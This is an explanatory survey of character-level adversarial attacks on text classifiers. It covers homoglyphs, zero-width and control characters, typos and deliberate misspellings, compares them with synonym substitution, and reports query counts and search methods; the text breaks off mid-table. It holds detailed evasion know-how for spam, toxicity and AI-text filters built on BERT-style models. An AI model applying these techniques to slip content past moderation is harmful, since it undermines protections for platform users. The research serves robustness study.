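# Character-level attacks on text classifiers: homoglyphs, zero-width characters and typos compared with word substitution

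## Text classifiers, tokens and adversarial edits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, toxic or acceptable, or written by a person or a language model. An attacker can sometimes make it choose the wrong category with small edits to the text. Character-level attacks alter single characters. The attacker may swap a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet (a homoglyph), insert a character that takes up no visible space (a zero-width character), or misspell a word on purpose (a typo attack). Word-level attacks replace whole words, usually with synonyms. Researchers often say that character edits fool classifiers less often than word replacements do, but take less effort.

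Google (2023) reported that Gmail, YouTube and Google Play rely on text classifiers to catch phishing, abusive comments and scams, and that senders already try to evade them with homoglyphs, invisible characters and keyword stuffing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) also lists detectors of rumours, clickbait, hate speech and misinformation as targets, along with sentiment analysis, which sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Much of the experimental work uses sentiment analysis. Few people have a reason to disguise a film review from a classifier, so these experiments stand in for cases where evasion matters, and their results may not carry over to a spam filter.

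The best-known target in the early literature is Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, describe how Perspective's makers took millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and trained a model on the ratings. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators. The service stops after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

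### From text to a score

Before a classifier can process text, software has to split it into units called tokens. Many older classifiers used whole words as tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the number of distinct words grows a little faster than the square root of the length of the text collection, so any fixed vocabulary will eventually be missing a word that appears in new text. Word-based classifiers replace every missing word with the same "unknown" token, so they treat a misspelled "heart" and a string of random letters identically. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) base their attack on this replacement in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*.

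Newer models mostly use subwords, which are pieces that can combine into words absent from the training data. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits unusual ones. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is a single token because it is in the vocabulary despite its length, while "beeaaaach" is split into several. In the extreme case, the tokenizer splits a word into single characters or bytes. Some classifiers instead treat every character as a token.

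Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and a neural network combines the vectors into a confidence value for every category. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes one such classifier, a commercial sentiment service that returns values for positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. The category with the highest value is the answer. The operator of a filter may instead set a threshold and hold back every comment that scores above it.

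None of this guarantees that the score follows the meaning of the sentence. When Hosseini and colleagues typed "It's stupid and wrong" into Perspective's demonstration page, it scored 89% for toxicity. With "not" in front of "stupid", it still scored 83%. If a classifier relies so heavily on particular words, an attacker can find those words and disguise them. Misspelling them is one way, because almost any misspelling falls outside the dictionary. Li and colleagues point out that English letters can form 26ⁿ strings of length n. For six letters, that is about 309 million strings, and only a tiny share of them are words.

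### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it but a human reader would not. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to pixel values could change a classifier's answer while the picture looked the same to people. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as x′ = x + η, where x is an input that the model f classifies correctly, η is a small perturbation, and f(x′) differs from the correct label y. An attacker may want any wrong label or a specific wrong label, but these aims are the same when there are only two categories, as in most filters.

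The formula suits pixels better than letters. One cannot add 0.01 to a word, and as Zhang and colleagues note, changes to text are usually visible and may alter what the text means. (Homoglyphs and zero-width characters are exceptions on visibility, which is much of their appeal.) Definitions for text therefore replace the sum with a similarity condition. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of a valid example:

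F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here F is the target model, the classifier that the attacker wants to mislead, Sim measures how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the researcher will accept. They add that human readers should still assign the original label and should find the text fluent and unchanged in meaning. In practice a second neural network computes Sim, and human judges check only a sample. A reported success therefore usually means that the classifier's label changed and the computed similarity was at least ε.

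The property that an adversarial edit must preserve depends on the task. For toxicity, Hosseini and colleagues define an adversarial example as a phrase that keeps the same abusive language but gets a much lower score. They contrast this with earlier work on hiding a writer's gender, where it does no harm if the edits mislead human readers too. For detectors of AI-written text, the property is who or what actually wrote the passage, since readers often cannot tell.

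All the attacks considered here are what security researchers call evasion attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion, which targets a finished model, from poisoning, which tampers with the training.

### What the attacker can observe

*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks on text into four classes by what the attacker knows about the target model.

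In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. The attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change in the confidence value as each part of the input changes, and use it to pick a damaging edit with little trial and error. *HotFlip* (2017) does this against a classifier that takes characters as tokens. White-box attacks can show how badly a model can fail, but outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial filter.

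In a score-based attack, the attacker can't see the model's weights but can submit text and get back confidence values. If deleting one word lowers the toxicity score from 0.92 to 0.60, for example, that word matters to the classifier, while a word whose deletion leaves the score at 0.92 can be left alone. By checking the score after each small edit, the attacker can move the text gradually towards the decision boundary.

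In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. Most single deletions then have no visible effect, since the label stays "toxic" whether the score is 0.92 or 0.60. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) ranks this as the most challenging of the settings it reviews. Zang and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by training their attack on a substitute model whose scores they can read, then applying what the attack learned to the real target, in the hope that the two models share weaknesses.

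A blind attack applies a fixed rule, such as inserting an invisible character after every letter, without using any information from the target classifier.

Papers use "black-box" for all of the last three, which obscures the differences between them. Most attacks described as black-box are score-based. Perspective suited these attacks well because its demonstration page showed anyone the score. A spammer, by contrast, may learn only whether a message arrived, and often doesn't learn even that.

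### Success rate, size of the change, number of queries

Nearly every study uses three measures. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives typical definitions. The success rate is the percentage of attacks that succeed, the query number is the number of submissions to the classifier for one text, and the modification rate is the percentage of words that differ from the original. A toy example shows how these measures work and where they can mislead.

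Suppose a sentiment classifier labels eight of ten film reviews correctly. If an attack makes it mislabel six of those eight, the attack's success rate is 6/8, or 75%. This calculation excludes the two reviews that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, here 80% and 20%, which gives the success rate as (80 − 20)/80.

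One of the six reviews is a sentence that Gao and colleagues use as an illustration, "this film has a special place in my heart", and the attack swaps two letters to make "herat". This changes one word in nine, a modification rate of 11%. Edit distance is a finer measure, defined as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Here it is 2, because the standard (Levenshtein) count has no swap operation and needs two replacements. If a word-level attack had replaced "heart" with "soul", the modification rate would again be 11%, but the edit distance would be 5. The misspelling is therefore as large as the synonym by modification rate and less than half its size by edit distance, and neither measure indicates which edit a reader would notice.

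The attacker used fourteen queries: one to get the original sentence's score, nine for copies with a different word missing from each, and four for misspellings of "heart", the last of which flipped the label. The number of queries matters because providers limit free use of their services, as Li and colleagues note, and because a burst of near-identical messages can expose the attacker. Hosseini and colleagues suggested early on that a platform could temporarily block users after several failed attempts.

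### From misspelled insults to synonym search

Work on character edits took shape in February 2017, when Hosseini and colleagues altered toxic phrases by hand and lowered the scores Perspective gave them. Doubling one letter of "idiot" lowered a sentence's score from 84% to 20%. In January 2018 Gao and colleagues automated the procedure with DeepWordBug. It estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's score, for example by replacing the word with the "unknown" token and measuring the drop, and then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. TextBugger, which Li and colleagues published in December 2018, ranks sentences first and then the words inside them. For each chosen word it tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Four of the edits change characters and the fifth substitutes a word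 of similar meaning, so a comparison that counts TextBugger as a character-level attack does not fully separate character edits from word substitution.

Much of the attention shifted to word-level attacks from 2019. Jin and colleagues objected that misspelling produces unnatural sentences, so their program TextFooler uses synonyms instead. It ranks the words by deleting each in turn, collects up to 50 near-synonyms for an important word, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tests the rest on the target model. But a synonym list ignores the sentence around the word, so Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, generated replacements with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words from their context. Both programs kept DeepWordBug's two-step plan of finding the words that matter and then changing them, and differed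 mainly in where the candidate replacements came from. Any claim that character edits need less computation should therefore account for the search method, the procedure for choosing where to edit and which edit to keep, because it accounts for part of the computation and character and word attacks can use the same one.

### The claim under examination

In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) ran three attacks against BERT and four related models on film reviews to see whether ordinary users could repeat such attacks with few changes and few queries. They conclude in the abstract that word attacks were more effective, but that character attacks and "more constrained" attacks were more practical and needed fewer changes and queries.

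Only one of the three attacks edits characters. The "more constrained" one, ChecklistAttack, replaces words, but only with options from a prepared list. The abstract gives a single conclusion about these two attacks, so a reader could easily assume that each part of it holds for the character attack by itself.

Applied to character edits, the sentence contains four claims: they succeed less often than word replacements, change less of the text, need fewer queries, and therefore suit attackers with little money, skill or access. The following sections test each claim separately because any one could be true without the others. For example, a blind attack sends no queries but can alter every word in the message.

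## Homoglyphs, zero-width characters and typos, and how they differ from word substitutions

A computer stores text as numbers, called code points, and displays it as shapes, called glyphs, which come from the font. In Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now uses for text, the code point for "A" is U+0041 (*Code point*, MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers). Several code points can share a glyph, and some code points have no glyph.

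People read text as glyphs, while classifiers receive it as code points. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) traces a family of attacks to this difference, since an attacker can change the code points without changing the glyphs. Typos and word substitutions change both, so a reader can see everything that the classifier receives.

### Each edit applied to one word

The table applies six edits to "heart" in "this film has a special place in my heart".

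| Edit | What the attacker does | What a reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | Replaces the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape | heart | Five characters, one from another alphabet |
| Zero-width character | Inserts an invisible character after "he" | heart | Six characters |
| Reordering | Stores two letters in the wrong order and adds control characters that swap them back on screen | heart | "herat" plus control characters |
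| Deletion | Inserts an extra letter followed by a backspace character | heart | The extra letter and the backspace, along with the rest |
| Typo | Swaps two letters | herat | herat |
| Word substitution | Chooses a synonym | soul | soul |

How well a homoglyph deceives a reader depends on the font and on how closely the attacker requires it to resemble the original letter. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and a longer list of characters that people might confuse. Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from the stricter list. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, found that their small dictionary of look-alikes had too little variety, so they switched to a software library with many more. Readers are more likely to notice an odd letter when the list is looser.

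Zero-width characters ordinarily mark where a line may break or control how neighbouring letters join in scripts such as Persian. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 invisible characters that an attacker could use, and describes a phishing method from 2018 in which senders put them inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters for Office 365. Whether these characters stay invisible also depends on the font. If it has no glyph for a rare character, most software draws a small box, which a reader will notice.

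Homoglyphs and invisible characters are useful only if they reach the reader unchanged. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested both over SMS and RCS, the newer messaging standard. Both arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

Reorderings use control characters that Unicode provides for mixing left-to-right scripts with right-to-left ones such as Arabic. They work in any font because they depend on the software that arranges the characters. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gives an example that could do harm, in which one reordering makes a stored "account 1234" appear on the screen as "account 2134". Deletions are harder to use because most programs do not copy deleted characters to the clipboard. An attacker usually has to submit the raw code points and can't rely on someone else to copy and paste the text.

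Typos are the only character edits in the table that a reader can see. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes a division between "human-like" attacks, such as misspelling, and "non-human-like" ones, such as homoglyphs. The division matters because people often write "herat" by accident but hardly ever put a Cyrillic letter in an English word unintentionally. A program that checks code points can therefore expose an invisible edit as an attack, whereas a typo passes that check and looks like an accident to readers.

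A word substitution passes both checks. "Soul" consists of ordinary letters, is spelled correctly, and is in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The risk is that the substitution changes the meaning. "A special place in my soul" is close to the original, but a list of near-synonyms for "heart" might also include "core" or "centre", and neither fits the sentence.

Roadhouse and colleagues compared the two risks directly in a competition on fooling misinformation classifiers. They attacked BERT classifiers on five tasks, using the same method each time to find important words. They then replaced either characters in those words with homoglyphs or the whole words with suggestions from the language models Llama 3 or Mistral. To measure how much meaning survived, they used BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how well one text preserves the sense of another. Random homoglyphs kept more of the meaning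 on all five tasks. In rumour detection, for example, they scored 0.56, against 0.37 for Llama 3's words and 0.40 for Mistral's.

But 0.56 is surprisingly low for a text that should look almost the same as the original. BLEURT builds on BERT and has its own tokenizer, so homoglyphs probably distort its scores as well as the target model's predictions. If so, the comparison understates how much meaning the homoglyphs preserve. The human ratings fit this explanation, since judges ranked the homoglyph entry second among six teams for preserving meaning, although it came fifth on the competition's automatic score.

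### Borderline cases

These categories sound clean, but several common edits fall between them.

Alsmadi and colleagues list inserting a space into a word, which turns "heart" into "he art", among TextBugger's five edits. A space has width, so it is not a zero-width character, and a reader can see the gap. This edit is best treated as a typo attack that inserts a space instead of a letter. Its effect on the model is unusual, though, because "he" and "art" are both common words, and the classifier receives two familiar tokens unrelated to affection.

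A digit in place of a letter can be a homoglyph or a deliberate misspelling, depending on how it looks on the reader's screen. In many fonts the digit 1 is almost indistinguishable from a lowercase "l", which makes it a homoglyph. A 4 in place of "a" resembles the letter only loosely, so a reader will see it as a deliberate misspelling. Homoglyphs need not come from a foreign alphabet. The Unicode Consortium has a category for confusable strings within a single script, as well as one for strings that mix scripts.

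Full-width letters are copies of the Latin alphabet that Unicode includes for East Asian typesetting, where each letter fills a square as wide as a Chinese character. They have their own code points and the same basic shapes as ordinary letters, so they meet the definition of a homoglyph, but a reader will notice the wide spacing. Software can convert them to ordinary letters using Unicode's normalisation rules. This does not work for Cyrillic look-alikes because, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) points out, decomposing characters by those rules does not repair a true homoglyph.

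Unicode has a single code point for "é", but a writer can also type "e" followed by a combining accent, a separate character that prints on top of it. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* uses "base character" for the letter but not for the accent. A combining accent adds no width to the line, so a definition based on width alone would count it as a zero-width character. However, the reader can see the accent, so "heárt" is in practice a misspelling, though it is easy to read because English readers are used to "café".

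The hardest case is a typo that produces another real word. Changing one letter turns "this film is not boring" into "this film is now boring". The attacker edited a character, but the classifier receives one familiar word in place of another, as in a word substitution. The edit also reverses the meaning, so a classifier that changes its label from favourable to unfavourable is correct, and the sentence isn't an adversarial example. Counting such cases as successes for a character-level attack overstates its power. Random typo generators will sometimes produce them, so typo attacks also need a check that the meaning is unchanged, even though papers mostly discuss that check in connection with synonyms.

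Papers do not always label attacks correctly. Roadhouse and colleagues, for instance, describe TextFooler as a character-based attack, although it replaces whole words with synonyms.

### How one character hides a word

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives an example of how a subword tokenizer handles a misspelled word. The tokenizer keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon", which differs by one letter, into three tokens, "bo", "##sf" and "##on". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word, so "##on" is a different vocabulary entry from the word "on".

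*Noisy Text Data* (2020) describes the rule behind such splits, which is to match the longest possible prefix. For "bosfon" the steps are:

1. The tokenizer finds no entry for the whole word.
2. It takes the longest entry that matches the beginning, which is "bo".
3. It applies the same rule to the remaining "sfon" and gets "##sf", then "##on".
4. The model looks up the vectors for these three entries and passes them on to its later layers.

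Because of the misspelling, the model never looks up the vector for "boston", so it doesn't use what it learned about that word in training, including any link between the word and a category. Likewise, a toxicity filter may strongly associate an insult with the toxic category, but that association has no effect if the insult is split into pieces.

The pieces are poor substitutes for the whole word. "Bo" begins many unrelated words, so its vector can't point to any one of them. The model also has little chance to learn useful vectors for pieces that are rare in its training data. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", a misspelling of "assembly" that splits into "ass" and the rare piece "sembly". "Ass" is common enough to have a well-trained vector, but it has the wrong meaning. Splitting a word can therefore give a classifier false evidence as well as remove real evidence.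 For example, a toxicity filter might give a sentence a higher score because the writer accidentally typed "asssembly".

Some misspellings do much less damage. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustness", which is split into two tokens, "robust" and "##ness", even when spelled correctly. Adding a third "s" to the end only adds the token "##s", so the piece that carries the meaning stays intact. This is one reason TextBugger benefits from trying several edits on each word.

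The choice of word matters even more. *Adv-BERT* tested a BERT sentiment classifier that classified 92.9% of sentences correctly. One typo in the most informative word, identified from the model's gradient, reduced accuracy to 69.0%, and three typos in the most informative words reduced it to 57.5%. One typo in the least informative word reduced it only to 91.7%. All of these typos break words into pieces, but the classifier relies mostly on a few words, so breaking the others has little effect.

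When a typo breaks a word into fragments, a model can sometimes still work out the word from those fragments and the words around it. When *Noisy Text Data* replaced BERT's subword tokenizer with one that splits only at spaces, so that a misspelling such as "natuee" reached the model as a single unfamiliar word, performance on misspelled text got worse. Subword tokens therefore make classifiers somewhat more robust to typos than the older word-based ones, even though they are also why a single letter can turn one token into three.

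According to Boucher and colleagues, homoglyphs and invisible characters both change the tokens a model receives, but in slightly different ways. An invisible character between two words may become an "unknown" token and leave both words intact. Inside a word, it may also split the word into shorter ones. A word with a homoglyph becomes either a rarer token, if the vocabulary includes one with that character, or "unknown". In a reordering attack, the model receives the letters in their stored order, and in a deletion attack it receives the letters that the reader's software has erased.

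The effect of these attacks depends heavily on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers first drop invisible characters, so inserting them has no effect. Others work on bytes, the units in which computers store code points, and need no "unknown" token. According to MDN, the Cyrillic letter "Ф" takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web. A byte-level tokenizer can always fall back on those bytes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) explains homoglyph attacks on a detector built from the language model RoBERTa by saying that common tokens become rare or unknown ones. But RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, so its tokens can become rare but not unknown.

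A word substitution does not interfere with tokenization. If an attacker replaces "heart" with "soul", the model still receives one token with a well-trained vector. If the classifier then changes its answer, it does so because it learned to give "heart" more weight than "soul" as a sign of a favourable review, though a reader would treat them alike. The attacker is exploiting a gap in what the classifier has learned about synonyms, whereas a character edit prevents the classifier from recognising the word.

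This difference also determines whether the edit can be undone. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters leave the text looking the same, so a program can map them back to the original, as *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) explains. A typo often leaves enough of the word for a spelling corrector to guess it. But if an attacker replaces "heart" with "soul", no rule can recover the original word, because nothing about "soul" indicates that it was substituted.

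### One and three invisible edits

Boucher and colleagues tested invisible edits on five tasks: translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, recognising names in text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked five open models and three commercial services, including Google's Perspective, without access to any model's weights. They allowed zero to five edits per sentence. Each edit was one invisible character, one homoglyph, one extra letter with a backspace to delete it, or one swap of neighbouring text using control characters. A swap inserts ten characters, so the same number of edits can change the text by different amounts.

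They placed the edits using differential evolution, a search method that starts from random candidates and combines the better ones over several rounds. They ran it with 32 candidates for at most ten rounds. A longer search would probably have found more damaging edits, so they regard their results as a lower bound.

Their abstract reports that one edit can significantly reduce a model's performance and that three can "functionally" break most models. They illustrate this with an English-to-French translation model and the sentence "And I think about my father". The translation of the unedited sentence scores 100, the maximum, on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

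One invisible character inside "about" lowers the score to 19.3. The French output now contains "un bout de course", as if the English had included the separate word "bout". With two invisible characters, one of them between "fat" and "her", the score is 12.4 and the translation is about body fat ("masse adipeuse"). With three, the score is 1.9 and the output is an unrelated remark about people's souls, though the English sentence still looks the same to a reader.

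The example shows the mechanism more clearly than any average could, because the wrong French words correspond to the pieces of the broken English words. But it is weak evidence for the general claim, because it is only one sentence and it involves translation rather than classification. A translation model has to translate every word, so each broken word can cause an error in the output, while a classifier chooses among a few labels and may still choose the right one.

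Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open toxicity classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences. Invisible characters, which had badly damaged the translation of "father", had no effect on this classifier, the open sentiment classifier or the model that recognises names. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' training data included invisible characters or, more probably in the case of IBM's classifier, that the tokenizer ignores them.

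The experiment on whether one sentence follows from another also tested attacks that aim for a particular label. The researchers tried to force each of the three possible labels in turn. Since one of the three is the correct label, the attack "succeeds" about a third of the time with no edits. With five edits, the success rate was 80.0% for a score-based attacker, who sees the model's confidence values, and 79.6% for a decision-based attacker, who sees only the chosen label. Seeing the confidence values therefore made little difference, at least with five edits and this search method.

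With a budget of ten edits, invisible attacks on the same RoBERTa model did about as well as five earlier attacks, two that misspell words and three that substitute them. This suggests that an attacker can hide the edits without losing much effectiveness, though the comparison covers only one budget and one model. An attacker who can make invisible edits also has little reason to stop at ten.

### Lost answers and token counts

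*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), a more recent paper from Intel, tests Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. Laya uses ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT. Khan and P applied fixed, blind edits to 566 short items written by a language model and counted how many of Laya's correct answers each edit made wrong.

The version they examined most closely, which they had fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic examples, answered 87.1% of the unedited items correctly, or about 493. The table gives the share of those items that it got wrong after they were edited.

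| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selectors (invisible characters that choose between forms of a glyph) after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Soft hyphens (normally invisible) at a 30% rate | 41.0% |
| Zero-width spaces after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
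| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes at a 30% rate | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

The zero-width spaces at the top of the table are invisible to a reader, and they were also the most damaging of these edits. Full-width letters and accents are plainly visible, so Khan and P are wrong to write that a reader cannot see any of the edits.

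Khan and P predicted that homoglyphs would do more harm than zero-width spaces or soft hyphens at the same rate, but their tests showed the opposite. An inserted character adds to the text and can also split the word around it, while a homoglyph only replaces an existing letter. This result is compatible with the failure of invisible characters against IBM's classifier, because Laya's tokenizer passes those characters on to the model. No general ranking of homoglyphs and zero-width characters can hold if the tokenizer determines whether one of them works at all.

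Their most interesting finding concerns token counts. For 16 character edits they compared the loss of correct answers with the growth in the number of tokens, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.96. This measure compares rankings. One ranks the edits by token growth and again by answers lost, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each edit, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of edits. Identical rankings give 1. With 16 edits, a value of 0.96 means that the squared differences add up to about 27, so a typical edit is only a place or two apart in the two rankings. The edits that broke the text into the most pieces were, almost without exception, the edits that cost the most answers.

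The tokenization account predicts that the rankings will agree, so disagreement would have been serious evidence against it. The correlation was almost as high for two other versions of Laya, at 0.95 and 0.93, but those versions share the same underlying model, so they add little independent support.

Extra tokens don't necessarily cause the errors. Several of the edits are the same change applied at different rates, such as Cyrillic look-alikes in 10%, 30% and all of the eligible letters. A higher rate breaks more words, produces more tokens and causes more errors, so the token count may just reflect how much of the text the attacker has damaged. A ranking also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so doubling the number of tokens need not double the number of errors.

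Length could also play a part. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, and the question and options come first, so an edit that multiplies the tokens could push the end of a long text out of range. Truncation can't explain the losses on very short items, such as the 34-character "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." A zero-width space takes three bytes, so even if the tokenizer splits it into single bytes, each original character leads to about four tokens and the whole text to about 136.

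Another of Khan and P's tests helps to separate the effect of length from that of damaged words. They added harmless filler sentences after the text, leaving every original word intact. A hundred words of filler reduced the number of correct answers by 17%, and three hundred words reduced it by 16%. So length, or the distraction that comes with it, does some harm, but tripling the filler did no further harm. The heaviest character edits caused a reduction four times as large. Broken words are the most likely reason for the bulk of that difference, though truncation may contribute in the longer items.

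The correlation also comes entirely from edits spread across a text without regard to its content. An attacker who chooses the right word can do a lot of damage with very few extra tokens. In *Adv-BERT*, a typo in the most informative word did far more harm than one in the least informative word, although each adds only a token or two. The damage may also stop increasing at some point. When *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* raised the share of homoglyphs from 20% to 30% in texts submitted to its RoBERTa detector, the share of texts that escaped detection stayed at 41%.

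Khan and P list other limits of their study. The items are synthetic, a language model supplied the labels, and every version of Laya has the same architecture, so the percentages may not carry over to real traffic or to other classifiers. They expect the ranking of the attacks to carry over better than the exact figures. In their tests, retraining on character noise removed only a small part of the weakness.

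Their study did not include word substitutions, and the correlation could not extend to them. Replacing "heart" with "soul" doesn't change the number of tokens, but a substitution like that can still change a classifier's answer. So although growth in the token count is a reasonable guide to how badly a blanket character edit will disrupt a model, it can't be used to compare character-level attacks with word-level ones.

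## How many queries an attack needs

An attacker who sees only a classifier's confidence values needs queries to find the words that influence the classifier's output and to test replacements for them. This applies to both misspellings and synonyms. Which of the two needs fewer queries depends on how the attacker searches and how many replacements there are to test.

### Ranked and greedy search

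Attacks test only some of the possible combinations of edits because there are too many to try them all. If each of n words has c candidate replacements, there are (c + 1)ⁿ − 1 possible altered texts, according to *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). For a 20-word review with four misspellings per word, that is about 95 trillion.

A ranked search starts by ranking the words by importance, as DeepWordBug and TextFooler do. This takes one query per word, or n in all. The attacker then tests c candidates for the most important word, keeps the best one, moves on to the next word, and stops when the label changes. If k words have to change, the total is about

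n + kc

A greedy search skips the ranking. The attacker tests every candidate for every word, keeps the single best edit, and repeats the whole process on the remaining words. The total for k edits is

c × [n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1)] = c × [kn − k(k − 1)/2]

Both formulas leave out the one query that scores the original text. The table applies them to a 20-word review in which three words have to change.

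| Candidates per word | Ranked search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 57 |
| 4 | 32 | 228 |
| 50 | 170 | 2,850 |

A longer text adds queries to a ranked search only while the words are being ranked, but it adds queries to every step of a greedy search. Greedy search tests actual edits on the current text, including any earlier changes, whereas the ranking measures only the effect of removing each word from the original.

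Greedy search needs fewer queries than ranked search when the average word has no more than about one candidate. With n words and c candidates per word, a single edit takes cn queries with greedy search and n + c with ranked search. On a task with short sentences and a very strict synonym filter, Yoo and colleagues found that greedy search averaged 7 queries and ranked search 22.

The ranked formula fits published measurements well. TextAttack, an open-source library that implements many published attacks, includes a version of DeepWordBug that tests four misspellings per word. In an example run from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, this version attacked film reviews averaging 19 words and changed 15.5% of the words, or about 2.9 per review. The formula gives 19 + 2.9 × 4, or about 31 queries per review, and the recorded average was 32.7.

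TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word. Jin and colleagues report that it used 166 queries against BERT on 20-word film reviews and changed 16.7% of the words. The formula gives 187 queries, but the measured figure should be somewhat lower because TextFooler discards unsuitable synonyms before testing them.

The DeepWordBug run targeted an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Against an LSTM trained on film reviews, TextFooler needed 126 queries, almost four times as many as DeepWordBug. A shorter synonym list removes most of this difference, so it is not strong evidence that character edits need fewer queries. Yoo and colleagues needed 36 queries to attack an LSTM on film reviews with a ranked search and synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. With a stricter list they needed 27, though that attack succeeded much less often.

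These averages also depend on which attacks a researcher counts. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks only, as does the TextAttack example. A failed search takes more queries because the attacker works through the whole list of words. On a 20-word review, a failed search could take 100 queries with four misspellings per word and 1,020 with fifty synonyms. An attack that often fails can therefore seem to need fewer queries than it does.

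### DeepWordBug's original procedure

The original DeepWordBug needs even fewer queries than TextAttack's version. Gao and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Compute an importance score for every word.
2. Sort the words by score.
3. Misspell the highest-ranked word and add the edit distance to a running total.
4. Move down the list until the total reaches a fixed budget, which was 30 in their main experiments.

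The attack queries the target model only for scoring. It doesn't test alternative misspellings or check the result after each edit, so a 20-word review takes about 21 queries however many words the attack changes. But the attacker may misspell far more words than necessary.

Besides replacing each word with the "unknown" token, which they call the "replace-1" score, Gao and colleagues tried three other ways to measure importance. The "temporal head" score is the change in confidence when the word is added to the text that precedes it:

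F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the score for "favorite" compares the classifier's confidence on "This is definitely my favorite" with its confidence on "This is definitely my". The "temporal tail" score compares its confidence on "favorite restaurant" with its confidence on "restaurant". The "combined" score adds the first score to the tail score multiplied by a weight.

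They note that a recurrent network such as an LSTM can produce every head score in one pass, since it processes the words in order. But a commercial service normally returns only the final result, so an attacker would have to submit each shortened text separately. The combined score would then need about 2n queries, or 40 for a 20-word review.

Ranking the words is well worth the queries it takes in this attack. On the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email, where messages average 190 words, misspelling randomly chosen words reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. With the same limit on edits, choosing words by the replace-1 score reduced it to 39.1%, and choosing them by the tail score reduced it to 25.8%.

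One misspelling per word was enough because this LSTM took whole words as tokens, so a second misspelling would almost always have produced the same "unknown" token. Gao and colleagues found that the type of misspelling made little difference. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that with subword and character tokens, each misspelling gives the model a different input. An attacker then has a reason to test several. The original DeepWordBug therefore needed very few queries partly because it attacked a kind of classifier that is no longer typical.

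### The same synonyms with different searches

Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method by varying it while keeping the candidate edits fixed. The table gives their results for attacks on BERT that use WordNet synonyms, tested on short film reviews and longer Yelp business reviews.

| Search method | Film reviews: success rate | Film reviews: queries | Yelp reviews: success rate | Yelp reviews: queries |
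|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, using the "unknown" token | 55.6% | 40 | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

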